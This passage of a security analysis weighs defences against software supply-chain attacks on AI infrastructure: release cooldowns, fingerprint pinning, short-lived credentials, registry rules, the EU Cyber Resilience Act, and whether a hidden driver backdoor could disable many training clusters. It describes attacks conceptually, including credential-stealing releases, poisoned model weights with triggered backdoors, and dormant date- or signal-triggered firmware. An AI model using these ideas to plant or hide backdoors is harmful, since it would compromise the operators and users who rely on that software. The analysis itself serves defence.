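A waiting period protects users only if someone else finds the problem before it ends. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, the longest known live time was 2.5 days, and a three-day wait would have kept out 40 of the 41 malicious releases, as many as a seven-day wait. Longer waits look better in a collection of ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, who popularised waiting periods in 2025. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten had windows of less than a week. The other two would have outlasted a seven-day wait.

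The cost is that security fixes arrive later. Suppose that an update is malicious with probability p and fixes a serious flaw with probability s, and that attackers exploit an unfixed flaw with probability h per day. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, a wait of c days is worthwhile when

p × F(c) > s × h × c,

where F(c) is the share of malicious releases that people withdraw within c days. From Santos-Grueiro's sample, F(3) is about 0.98. If h is 1%, a three-day wait pays off only if there is at least one malicious release for every 33 serious fixes. Malicious updates to established packages are probably much rarer than that. If h is 0.01%, one in about 3,300 is enough. Most flaws are unlikely to need fixing within three days, but the few that attackers exploit immediately can make a wait without exceptions a bad bargain.

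Exempting security fixes from the wait avoids most of this problem. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing ordinary updates but proposes security updates immediately. GitHub, quoted in SecurityWeek, says three days gets past "the window where most of these attacks live" without delaying updates unnecessarily. pnpm (2025), the maker of an alternative installer for npm packages, describes a newsroom that waits but lets named versions with urgent fixes through. An exemption works only once someone has identified the release as a fix. Projects sometimes repair a flaw before announcing it, and those repairs still have to wait.

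The tools also delay different actions. Dependabot delays only its update proposals, so a developer who installs a package by hand can still get a release that is minutes old. pnpm delays installation itself, and its *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives the default wait as one day. According to blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*, npm's installer has offered a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

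#### What happens if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install new releases use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that the defence cannot work if a whole community adopts it, because nobody would be left to discover the attack. The objection has some force, because an ordinary user found LiteLLM's malicious release in March.

But waiting can keep most of its benefit even if many people do it. Suppose only ordinary users discover malicious releases, and discovery takes twice as long when half as many people install them early. If 90% of users wait, the median live time in Santos-Grueiro's sample rises from 3.1 hours to 31 hours, which is longer than a one-day wait but well within a three-day one. In practice, security firms also inspect new packages that they don't use themselves. Outside researchers found both the TanStack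 attack and LiteLLM's October release. If everyone waited, the defence would depend entirely on these researchers and their scanners, which can miss code that stays inactive during a test.

#### Backdoors that stay quiet for months

Delaying updates by a few days would not have helped against XZ Utils or the Orion backdoor, which customers had for almost nine months before anyone identified it. Delaying all updates by nine months would leave users with old software, and a patient attacker could remain inactive for longer.

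Waiting much longer to adopt new versions can work if someone maintains the old ones. Debian's stable release keeps its packages largely unchanged for about two years, while its maintainers add security fixes to them. The XZ Utils backdoor never reached the stable release. This maintenance takes continuous work, and AI developers who need support for new chips and models often can't use software that old.

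A waiting period also does not protect against accidental flaws that nobody has discovered. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security tools, points out that such flaws can be in packages that passed it long ago.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Pinning protects a user from a new release only if the pin identifies the contents. When TeamPCP moved the tags of the Trivy component to malicious code, pipelines that had pinned a tag received that code, but a pipeline that had pinned the clean version by its fingerprint would have kept it. Container image tags such as "latest" can be moved in the same way.

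Short-lived credentials make old leaks less useful to attackers. The LiteLLM master key still worked 136 days after the company exposed it. If it had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working in late August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. But a short lifetime doesn't stop an intruder who is inside the workflow while the credential is valid. TanStack's attackers used a temporary token within minutes.

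Requiring a person to approve each release from a device the attackers did not control would have stopped them. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule days before it was attacked in October. Wang adds that the owner's stolen token would have let the attacker remove the rule, though changing it might have drawn attention. The token also worked without another two-factor check, because GitHub's command-line tool had issued it after the owner logged in.

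Isolated builds limit a malicious tool's access to secrets such as the publishing credentials that Trivy could read in LiteLLM's pipeline. Isolation does not help when the malicious code is in an input that the build is supposed to use, because the build service will include it in the release. This happened with the XZ Utils archive, and stopping that attack would have required a stricter separation between the test files and the compile step.

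Blocking outbound traffic can prevent theft even after malicious code has run. The SolarWinds intruders could not get into some customers' servers because those servers could not reach the internet. Build machines suit such limits because they usually need to reach only a few addresses. Attackers can still send stolen data through the addresses an operator allows. The original Shai-Hulud worm put stolen secrets on GitHub, which most build machines have to reach. The TanStack attackers sent theirs through an encrypted messenger's file service instead of a server of their own, so the address would not have been on a list of known criminal addresses. Allowing only approved addresses would have blocked it.

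Records kept away from the affected machines help establish what an intruder did. Grafana Labs, a software company that the TanStack attack also affected, gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the production code Grafana Labs delivers to users. This finding is stronger evidence than the company's own assurance, but it depends on how complete the logs were.

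#### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a protected part of a computer fingerprints the firmware and other software as the machine starts, then signs the fingerprints with a key that should never leave the chip. A remote system compares the fingerprints with approved ones, and a match establishes that the machine started with the approved software. The owner of a model's weights can use this to release the decryption key only to approved machines, so a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot open it elsewhere.

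Attestation would expose firmware that an intruder altered after the maker released it. It would miss a backdoor in an official update, because the operator would have approved that version's fingerprint. It also can't rule out that an intruder has exploited a flaw since the machine started.

The chip must also protect its key. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they read the memory traffic of fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered keys that could sign false attestations. The attack requires physical access, so it matters most when the operator does not trust the data centre or its staff.

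### The defences against five attacks

The marks in the table are judgements that assume users enforce each check and the attacker doesn't adapt. "Poisoned model" means weights that have a triggered backdoor from poisoned training data and are stored in a file format that cannot run code.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
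| Maker's signature | Miss: SolarWinds signed it | Miss: the maintainer signed it | Miss: PyPI did not require one | Miss: the project's pipeline signed it | Miss: the poisoning came before signing |
| Expected source and pipeline | Miss: both were genuine | Limit: the hidden script would have had to be in the public repository | Stop: the upload bypassed the pipeline | Stop: the image's record named the wrong source | Miss: an accurate training record would look normal |
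| Independent rebuild | Stop: a clean machine would give a different file | Miss: rebuilders would use the same archive | Stop: the public source lacked the code | Stop: the real source lacked the code | Miss: the same data could plant it again |
| Three-day wait | Miss: hidden for months | Miss: hidden for weeks | Stop: live for 40 minutes | Stop: live for under three hours | Miss: the trigger may stay secret |
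| Pinned fingerprints | Limit: safe until the next update | Limit: safe until the next update | Stop: earlier releases were clean | Stop: earlier releases were clean | Miss: the pinned weights are poisoned |
| Short-lived credentials | Miss: the intruders altered the build | Miss: the attacker had permission | Limit: the thief would have had to act quickly | Stop: the leaked key would have expired | Miss: poisoning public data needs no credential |
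| Isolated builds | Limit: the intruders would have had to re-enter each clean build | Miss: the malicious archive was the build's normal input | Stop: Trivy could not have read the publishing credentials | Miss: the pipeline built the source it received | Miss: the data is a normal input |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Stop: the backdoor could not have reached its operators | Miss: the attacker connects to the server | Limit: stolen data needs a permitted address | Limit: stolen data needs a permitted address | Limit: it can block a download but not a harmful answer |

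Customers could not have independently rebuilt Orion, because SolarWinds's source code was private. Hardware attestation would probably not have detected any of the five attacks, since in each case the operator had accepted the malicious version as genuine.

The defences work best against the two LiteLLM attacks, which relied on stolen credentials and quickly became visible. They are much weaker against the poisoned model, where only blocking traffic helps, and only partly. An operator can still limit that model's access to files and tools, but would not learn from any of these checks that the limits are needed.

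### New rules at the registries

Registries changed several defaults in 2026, which matters because users often leave optional protections off. GitHub, which owns npm, lists changes that would have interrupted the TanStack attack at different points. Since June, its standard tool for fetching source code has refused by default to fetch an outsider's code in the situation the attackers exploited. Less trusted workflows also can no longer change the shared cache that release workflows use.

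Version 12 of npm's installer followed in July. It no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts or fetches dependencies directly from source repositories unless the user allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The malicious TanStack packages used both methods. These defaults don't stop code that runs only when a program uses the package, as in the first malicious LiteLLM release.

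npm has also restricted publishing credentials. It ended its oldest type of token in November 2025 and, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), capped the life of newer tokens that can publish at 90 days. Some of these tokens can skip the second login step so that automated systems can use them. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced in July that such tokens could no longer add maintainers or create more tokens, and around January 2027 they will lose the ability to publish directly.

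Automated systems will still be able to use staged publishing, which npm introduced in May. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the pipeline uploads a release and a maintainer approves it before others can install it. Projects have to opt in for their trusted workflows. Doing so would have prevented TanStack's attackers from publishing with the workflow's token alone.

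Since July, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen credential could add a malicious file to a release that was years old. A user who had pinned only the version number might then have received the new file, and waiting for a release to reach a certain age would not have prevented this. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says nobody is known to have exploited this gap. The new rule inconveniences few projects. Before adopting it, PyPI found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for the newest version of Python more than 14 days after a release. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* had earlier counted 1,295 projects across the registry that had added any file that late in about a year.

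### The EU's reporting duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, along with severe security incidents. An incident counts as severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's systems, which describes a supply-chain compromise well.

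The manufacturer must warn ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or an incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Volunteers who give away software outside any business are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. A model that customers can reach only as an online service may also fall outside the law, because it mainly covers products.

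A warning within 24 hours would usually come too late to stop installations of a release like LiteLLM's, which was gone within three hours. It could still prompt victims to cancel stolen credentials before anyone used them. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer learns about a backdoor, so the law would not have shortened the many months SolarWinds took to discover its intruders.

The Act's security requirements for products apply from 11 December 2027. They require manufacturers to list at least each product's direct dependencies. A manufacturer could meet that minimum without listing XZ Utils, which reached OpenSSH only through another library.

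## Could one quiet compromise threaten many AI systems at once?

The claim that one compromise could harm many AI operators together depends on five premises:

1. Many AI operators share a component.
2. They accept changes to it with little independent checking.
3. A harmful change can remain hidden until it has spread.
4. The attacker can use it against many operators together.
5. Recovery would be too slow to prevent serious harm.

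A single attack has to meet all five conditions, so finding a different case for each isn't enough. LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 reached users who had checked nothing, but they were gone within an hour. Juniper's altered firewalls went unnoticed for three years, but the change only let an attacker gain access or read traffic, one customer at a time.

If each premise has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, one attempt has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of satisfying all five. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 47%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

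### Shared components and unchecked changes

There is strong evidence that operators share the lower layers of their software, especially Nvidia's drivers, Linux and PyTorch. There is much less evidence about how many operators run any one gateway or agent tool, because published studies count packages rather than companies.

Operators can also share a supplier that has nothing to do with AI. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, sent its servers a faulty configuration file that crashed them. ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to rival companies, both became hard to reach. The outage was an accident, and Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours, but it shows that a fault at one shared supplier can disrupt several AI services at once.

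There is also strong evidence that operators check little. Few people read changes to the packages they install, and most operators couldn't read the changes to a driver. Nvidia has published the source code of part of its driver since 2022, but the CUDA libraries and much of the firmware remain closed. Engineers test a new driver for crashes and lost speed before putting it on a large cluster, but a dormant function causes neither.

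However, operators who install updates without checking them may still install them slowly. Suppose that clusters change their drivers twice a year on average, at random times. In the earlier model of how a release spreads, a malicious driver would take about four months to reach half of them and about 14 months to reach 90%. The backdoor would also have to survive in every new version that the maker released during that time.

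### Staying hidden until the change has spread

A compromise in ordinary software can stay hidden for a long time. Orion's customers had the backdoor for almost nine months before anyone identified it. There is no public case of a compromise staying hidden for similarly long in a component made specifically for AI.

Records of other intrusions suggest that patient attackers often stay for months. In 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security firm Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations. In 2024, 7.5% of intruders went undetected for more than a year, according to the *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). However, these figures describe intruders in one organisation at a time, and many more people might notice code that runs in thousands of organisations.

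This is a serious objection to the whole argument, because the wide use that makes a component attractive also gives it more potential discoverers. If each of n operators has an independent chance q of exposing the change on any day, the chance that it is still secret after t days is

(1 − q)^(nt).

If each of 10,000 operators has a one-in-a-million chance per day of detecting a backdoor, it has a 41% chance of going undetected for 90 days but less than a 2% chance of going undetected for 14 months. An attacker who needs 14 months to reach most clusters would probably fail.

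The result depends almost entirely on q. If this daily chance were ten times smaller, the backdoor would have about a 65% chance of lasting the 14 months. A dormant backdoor gives operators very little to notice, so q could easily be that low or lower. Operators' chances of detecting it also aren't independent. If most of them rely on the same few scanners and those scanners miss the code, another thousand operators would add almost nothing to the overall chance of detection. Someone must also recognise what they have seen. The US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from an Orion server months before anyone understood it.

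There is therefore moderate evidence that such a compromise could stay hidden. Attackers have hidden compromises in comparable products, but a backdoor that does something visible is harder to hide when many people use the product.

### Using the access against many operators together

Operators' systems differ, so one payload may not work everywhere. The XZ Utils backdoor targeted particular Linux distributions on one type of processor. An AI company may have its own scheduler, storage and training code, so an attacker who wanted to steal weights or subtly damage a training run would need to understand each company's setup.

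Crude attacks need much less knowledge of their targets. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed Windows machines that otherwise had little in common. Code that steals credentials can search the standard places where common tools store them, as LiteLLM's malicious releases did. The objection therefore applies mainly to selective theft and precise sabotage, and much less to shutting systems down or collecting passwords.

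An attacker may also have good reason to leave most victims alone. A competent spy, for example, has little interest in harming everyone at once. According to Google Cloud, the SolarWinds intruders could pick targets to suit their intelligence priorities, and they never used most of the access they had.

But the spies' restraint reflects their goals and doesn't show that they couldn't have done more. The attackers who compromised M.E.Doc had similar access to its users and used it to release NotPetya. A government might also save a backdoor for a war, when secrecy would matter less than disruption. The risk to its own country's AI companies might still deter it from using the backdoor, but less so if countries came to rely on different chips, as China's government would like.

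There is good evidence that an attacker can use one compromise to cause simple disruption or steal credentials across many systems at once. No known attacker has used one compromised component to sabotage several AI developers.

### How long recovery would take

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economic cost of cyberattacks, argues that this cost is naturally limited because the damage can be reversed. After Hurricane Ida, repair crews had tens of thousands of damaged places to fix and sometimes had trouble reaching them. Software that has stopped working is often much easier to restore, since one good copy can replace any number of bad ones.

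How well this applies to an AI cluster depends on what the attacker damages. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. If administrators can replace a bad driver over the network, the work might take hours. If a technician must spend 15 minutes at each server, 50 technicians working around the clock need about two and a half days. If the firmware is damaged and each server takes two hours to repair with separate equipment, they need about three weeks.

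A simultaneous attack would make this worse. An operator with a few hundred ruined chips can order replacements or rent capacity elsewhere, but if many operators needed replacements at once, they would compete for the same stock, specialists and spare capacity.

The theft of data or weights can't be reversed, and quiet damage to a training run can waste far more time than a shutdown.

The harm also depends on what has stopped. A three-week pause in training would be expensive for the developer, but few other people would notice it soon. The same pause in a service that hospitals or banks rely on could be dangerous, especially if their backup provider had stopped too. The premise that recovery would be slow has the weakest support of the five. No AI company is known to have gone through an attack that would test it, and the one accident that stopped rival AI services at the same time lasted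 only hours.

### What the intrusion statistics count

Another reply to the argument is that supply-chain attacks are rare. Tan and colleagues cite Mandiant's 2025 report for the claim that supply-chain compromise accounts for 0.2% of initial intrusions. That number matches a line in the report's appendix, which lists how often each attacker technique appeared in the firm's 2024 investigations. It is not in the main chart of how intrusions began, which lists software flaws first at 33%, followed by stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 14%. The chart also leaves out the 34% of intrusions whose starting point investigators could not determine.

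The 0.2% probably represents a single case, because the appendix's percentages rise in steps of about 0.23 percentage points, which fits a total of roughly 440 investigations. One case in 440 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3%. The same line in the following year's report is 1.7%, which by the same reasoning is about seven cases in 410, one of them involving hardware. The apparent eightfold rise may therefore reflect only six more cases.

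A single campaign can account for most of the supply-chain intrusions recorded in a year. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022*, supply-chain compromise was the second most common way attackers got in, at 17% of intrusions whose starting point was known, up from less than 1% a year earlier. SolarWinds accounted for 86% of those cases, and without it the share would have been between 2% and 3%. In Dark Reading's *3 Flaws, 1 War Dominated Cyber-Threat Landscape in 2022*, Mandiant analyst Luke McNamara also said that such spikes can reflect one incident rather than a lasting trend.

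Other categories may also include some victims of supply-chain attacks. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid account. If a malicious package stole a company's cloud key in March and a criminal used it in June, investigators who saw only the June login could easily put the case in that category.

#### Attacks missing from the record

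An attack that nobody discovers never becomes an investigation. The share of recorded intrusions is thus least informative about the kind of attack that matters here. Reasoning from the record still gives a rough idea of how many might be hidden. If attackers plant backdoors in widely used products at a steady rate, the average number hidden at any moment is

number planted per year × average years hidden.

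If one such backdoor were planted every two years and each stayed hidden for 18 months, an average of 0.75 would be hidden at any time. Both inputs can only come from backdoors that were found, so an estimate based on known cases is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much. The lack of data on undiscovered backdoors is a good reason not to treat 0.2% as reassuring, but it isn't evidence that many AI systems already contain hidden backdoors.

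The figure also omits dormant access. A backdoor may be present in thousands of companies before it causes any intrusion that someone would investigate. Even an accurate frequency would not measure the size of the worst case, just as the number of fires in a city doesn't show how far the largest could spread. The statistics are still useful to an ordinary company deciding what to fix first, because its next intruder is much more likely to come through an unpatched server than through a planted backdoor.

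### The dispute over cyber catastrophe

Security specialists have disagreed for decades about whether a cyberattack could cause a catastrophe. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that predictions of one, which began in the mid-1990s, have never come true. It counts only events that cause casualties and destruction on a mass scale, which excludes NotPetya despite the billions it cost.

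Insurers use a wider definition. Lawfare describes systemic cyber risk, or cyber catastrophe, as an attack that causes losses at many companies at about the same time. This definition fits the question about AI operators better, since several of them could fail from the same cause without anyone being hurt.

The losses so far have been large but manageable. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 attacks since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer's earlier count, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, put the total cost of 21 events at up to $310.4 billion after inflation, or about $15 billion each. NotPetya, at $11.9 billion, was below average. His *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* reports that four events within 16 months cost only $5.7 billion together, which he takes as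 a sign that the danger remains manageable even if attacks are becoming more frequent.

These totals rest on poor data, as Johansmeyer admits. He found 93 estimates in 20 sources, several of them popular articles ranking the worst computer viruses. Ten of the 24 events had only one estimate, or several identical ones that may have come from the same place. The list also excludes attacks on a single victim, however expensive.

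Even perfect data on past attacks couldn't rule out a much worse one. If no attack has cost a trillion dollars in about 27 years, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. We can infer even less from this record about attacks on AI infrastructure, because large AI services have existed for only a few of those years.

Eling, however, warns in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that a severe disruption could set off a chain reaction through the economy. Those who share this worry often cite near misses. WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files, spread across 150 countries in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. It slowed sharply after a researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing at first that this would stop it. The backdoor in XZ Utils nearly reached the stable versions of major Linux distributions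 before Andres Freund found it while investigating a half-second delay. Sceptics can fairly reply that someone stopped both attacks. But luck played a part each time, and a record of limited losses doesn't show how close some of them came to being larger.

The better argument for expecting larger losses is that computing has become more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, and many AI operators rent from them. A loss estimate based on the more scattered computer systems of 1998 or 2005 may be too low for an economy that depends on so few suppliers.

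#### Insurers' scenarios

In 2017, the insurance market Lloyd's of London worked with Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, to estimate the losses from such an event. BetaNews' *How large would the financial losses get* describes their scenario, in which attackers put malicious code into a cloud provider's software and it spreads to customers around the world. A year later, the code activates and crashes millions of computers. Lloyd's estimated an average loss of $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one, with a possible $121 billion at the top of the range.

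The scenario closely resembles the argument about AI, but it assumes that argument's most disputed premises: that the attackers get in, that nobody finds the code for a year, and that the code works on customers' machines when activated. The estimate is therefore useful for judging how much such an attack would cost, but not how likely it is.

Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2014) modelled a slower kind of damage, in which a hidden fault in software from a fictional company, Sybil, makes businesses' information unreliable. The most extreme versions do almost as much damage as the financial crisis of 2007–2012. Investment returns suffer mainly in the years after the attack, while distrust of information persists. This scenario differs from the cloud scenario in a way that is relevant to AI. People notice a crash and start repairing it immediately, but they can't repair corrupted results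 until they know which ones are corrupted.

In a later scenario, from 2023, Lloyd's estimated that a broad attack on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, about 11 times Johansmeyer's total for all 21 earlier events. Johansmeyer doubts such figures because they are extrapolated so far from so little data. That is a good reason to doubt the number, but such an attack could still happen, and the same objection applies to anyone who claims to know that losses will stay small.

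Insurers' behaviour suggests they haven't settled this question. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, have more than $600 billion in capital. Yet Lawfare reports that while insurers buy separate protection against hurricanes, cyber insurers tend to hand over a fixed share of their business instead of buying such protection against a systemic event.

### Two hypothetical attacks

Two hypothetical cases make the premises easier to compare. In the first, criminals publish a malicious version of a popular AI gateway, which steals credentials from every machine that installs it and immediately sends them to the criminals. In the second, an intruder breaks into the company that makes a driver used by most training clusters and adds a dormant backdoor to the driver. The backdoor will stop the chips when it receives a signal or on a set date.

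| Premise | Credential thief in a gateway | Dormant backdoor in a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Many operators share the component | Partly: many companies use gateways, but a large developer may not need one | Yes, except operators with other makers' chips |
| They check changes very little | Yes: many machines install new versions automatically | Yes: most cannot read or rebuild the driver, though they test its speed and stability |
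| The change stays hidden until it has spread | No: mass theft is conspicuous, and similar releases lasted hours | Possibly: nothing visible happens, but the spread could take more than a year |
| The attacker can act against many together | Partly: collection is automatic, but exploiting each victim takes more work | Yes for a shutdown, if the trigger works |
| Recovery is too slow | Usually not: owners can cancel credentials, but stolen data is gone | Unclear: hours for a bad driver, weeks or longer for damaged firmware |

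The gateway attack is by far the more likely of the two, since criminals have already carried out two very similar attacks. It could hurt hundreds of companies, and a stolen publishing credential could start another attack. But the victims would suffer at different times and in different ways, and most would keep running. It could become the more dangerous of the two if one of the stolen credentials belonged to someone who maintains a component in a lower layer.

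The driver attack comes closer to meeting all five premises, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it. It is also harder than it appears in the table, because either kind of trigger limits the attacker. A remote signal lets the attacker choose the moment and the victims, but many training clusters accept no outside traffic. A set date works without outside contact, but the attacker can't easily cancel it, and it would stop friendly clusters along with hostile ones.

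Operators can also test for a backdoor triggered on a set date by running a new driver on a few isolated machines with their clocks set a year or two ahead. This would expose a simple version of the backdoor but not one with a more complicated condition. Keeping part of a cluster on an older driver would help against both, provided the older version is clean, because the operator would lose only some of its capacity and would have a working driver to return to. However, the operator would have to maintain two versions, and the older one would lack some security fixes.
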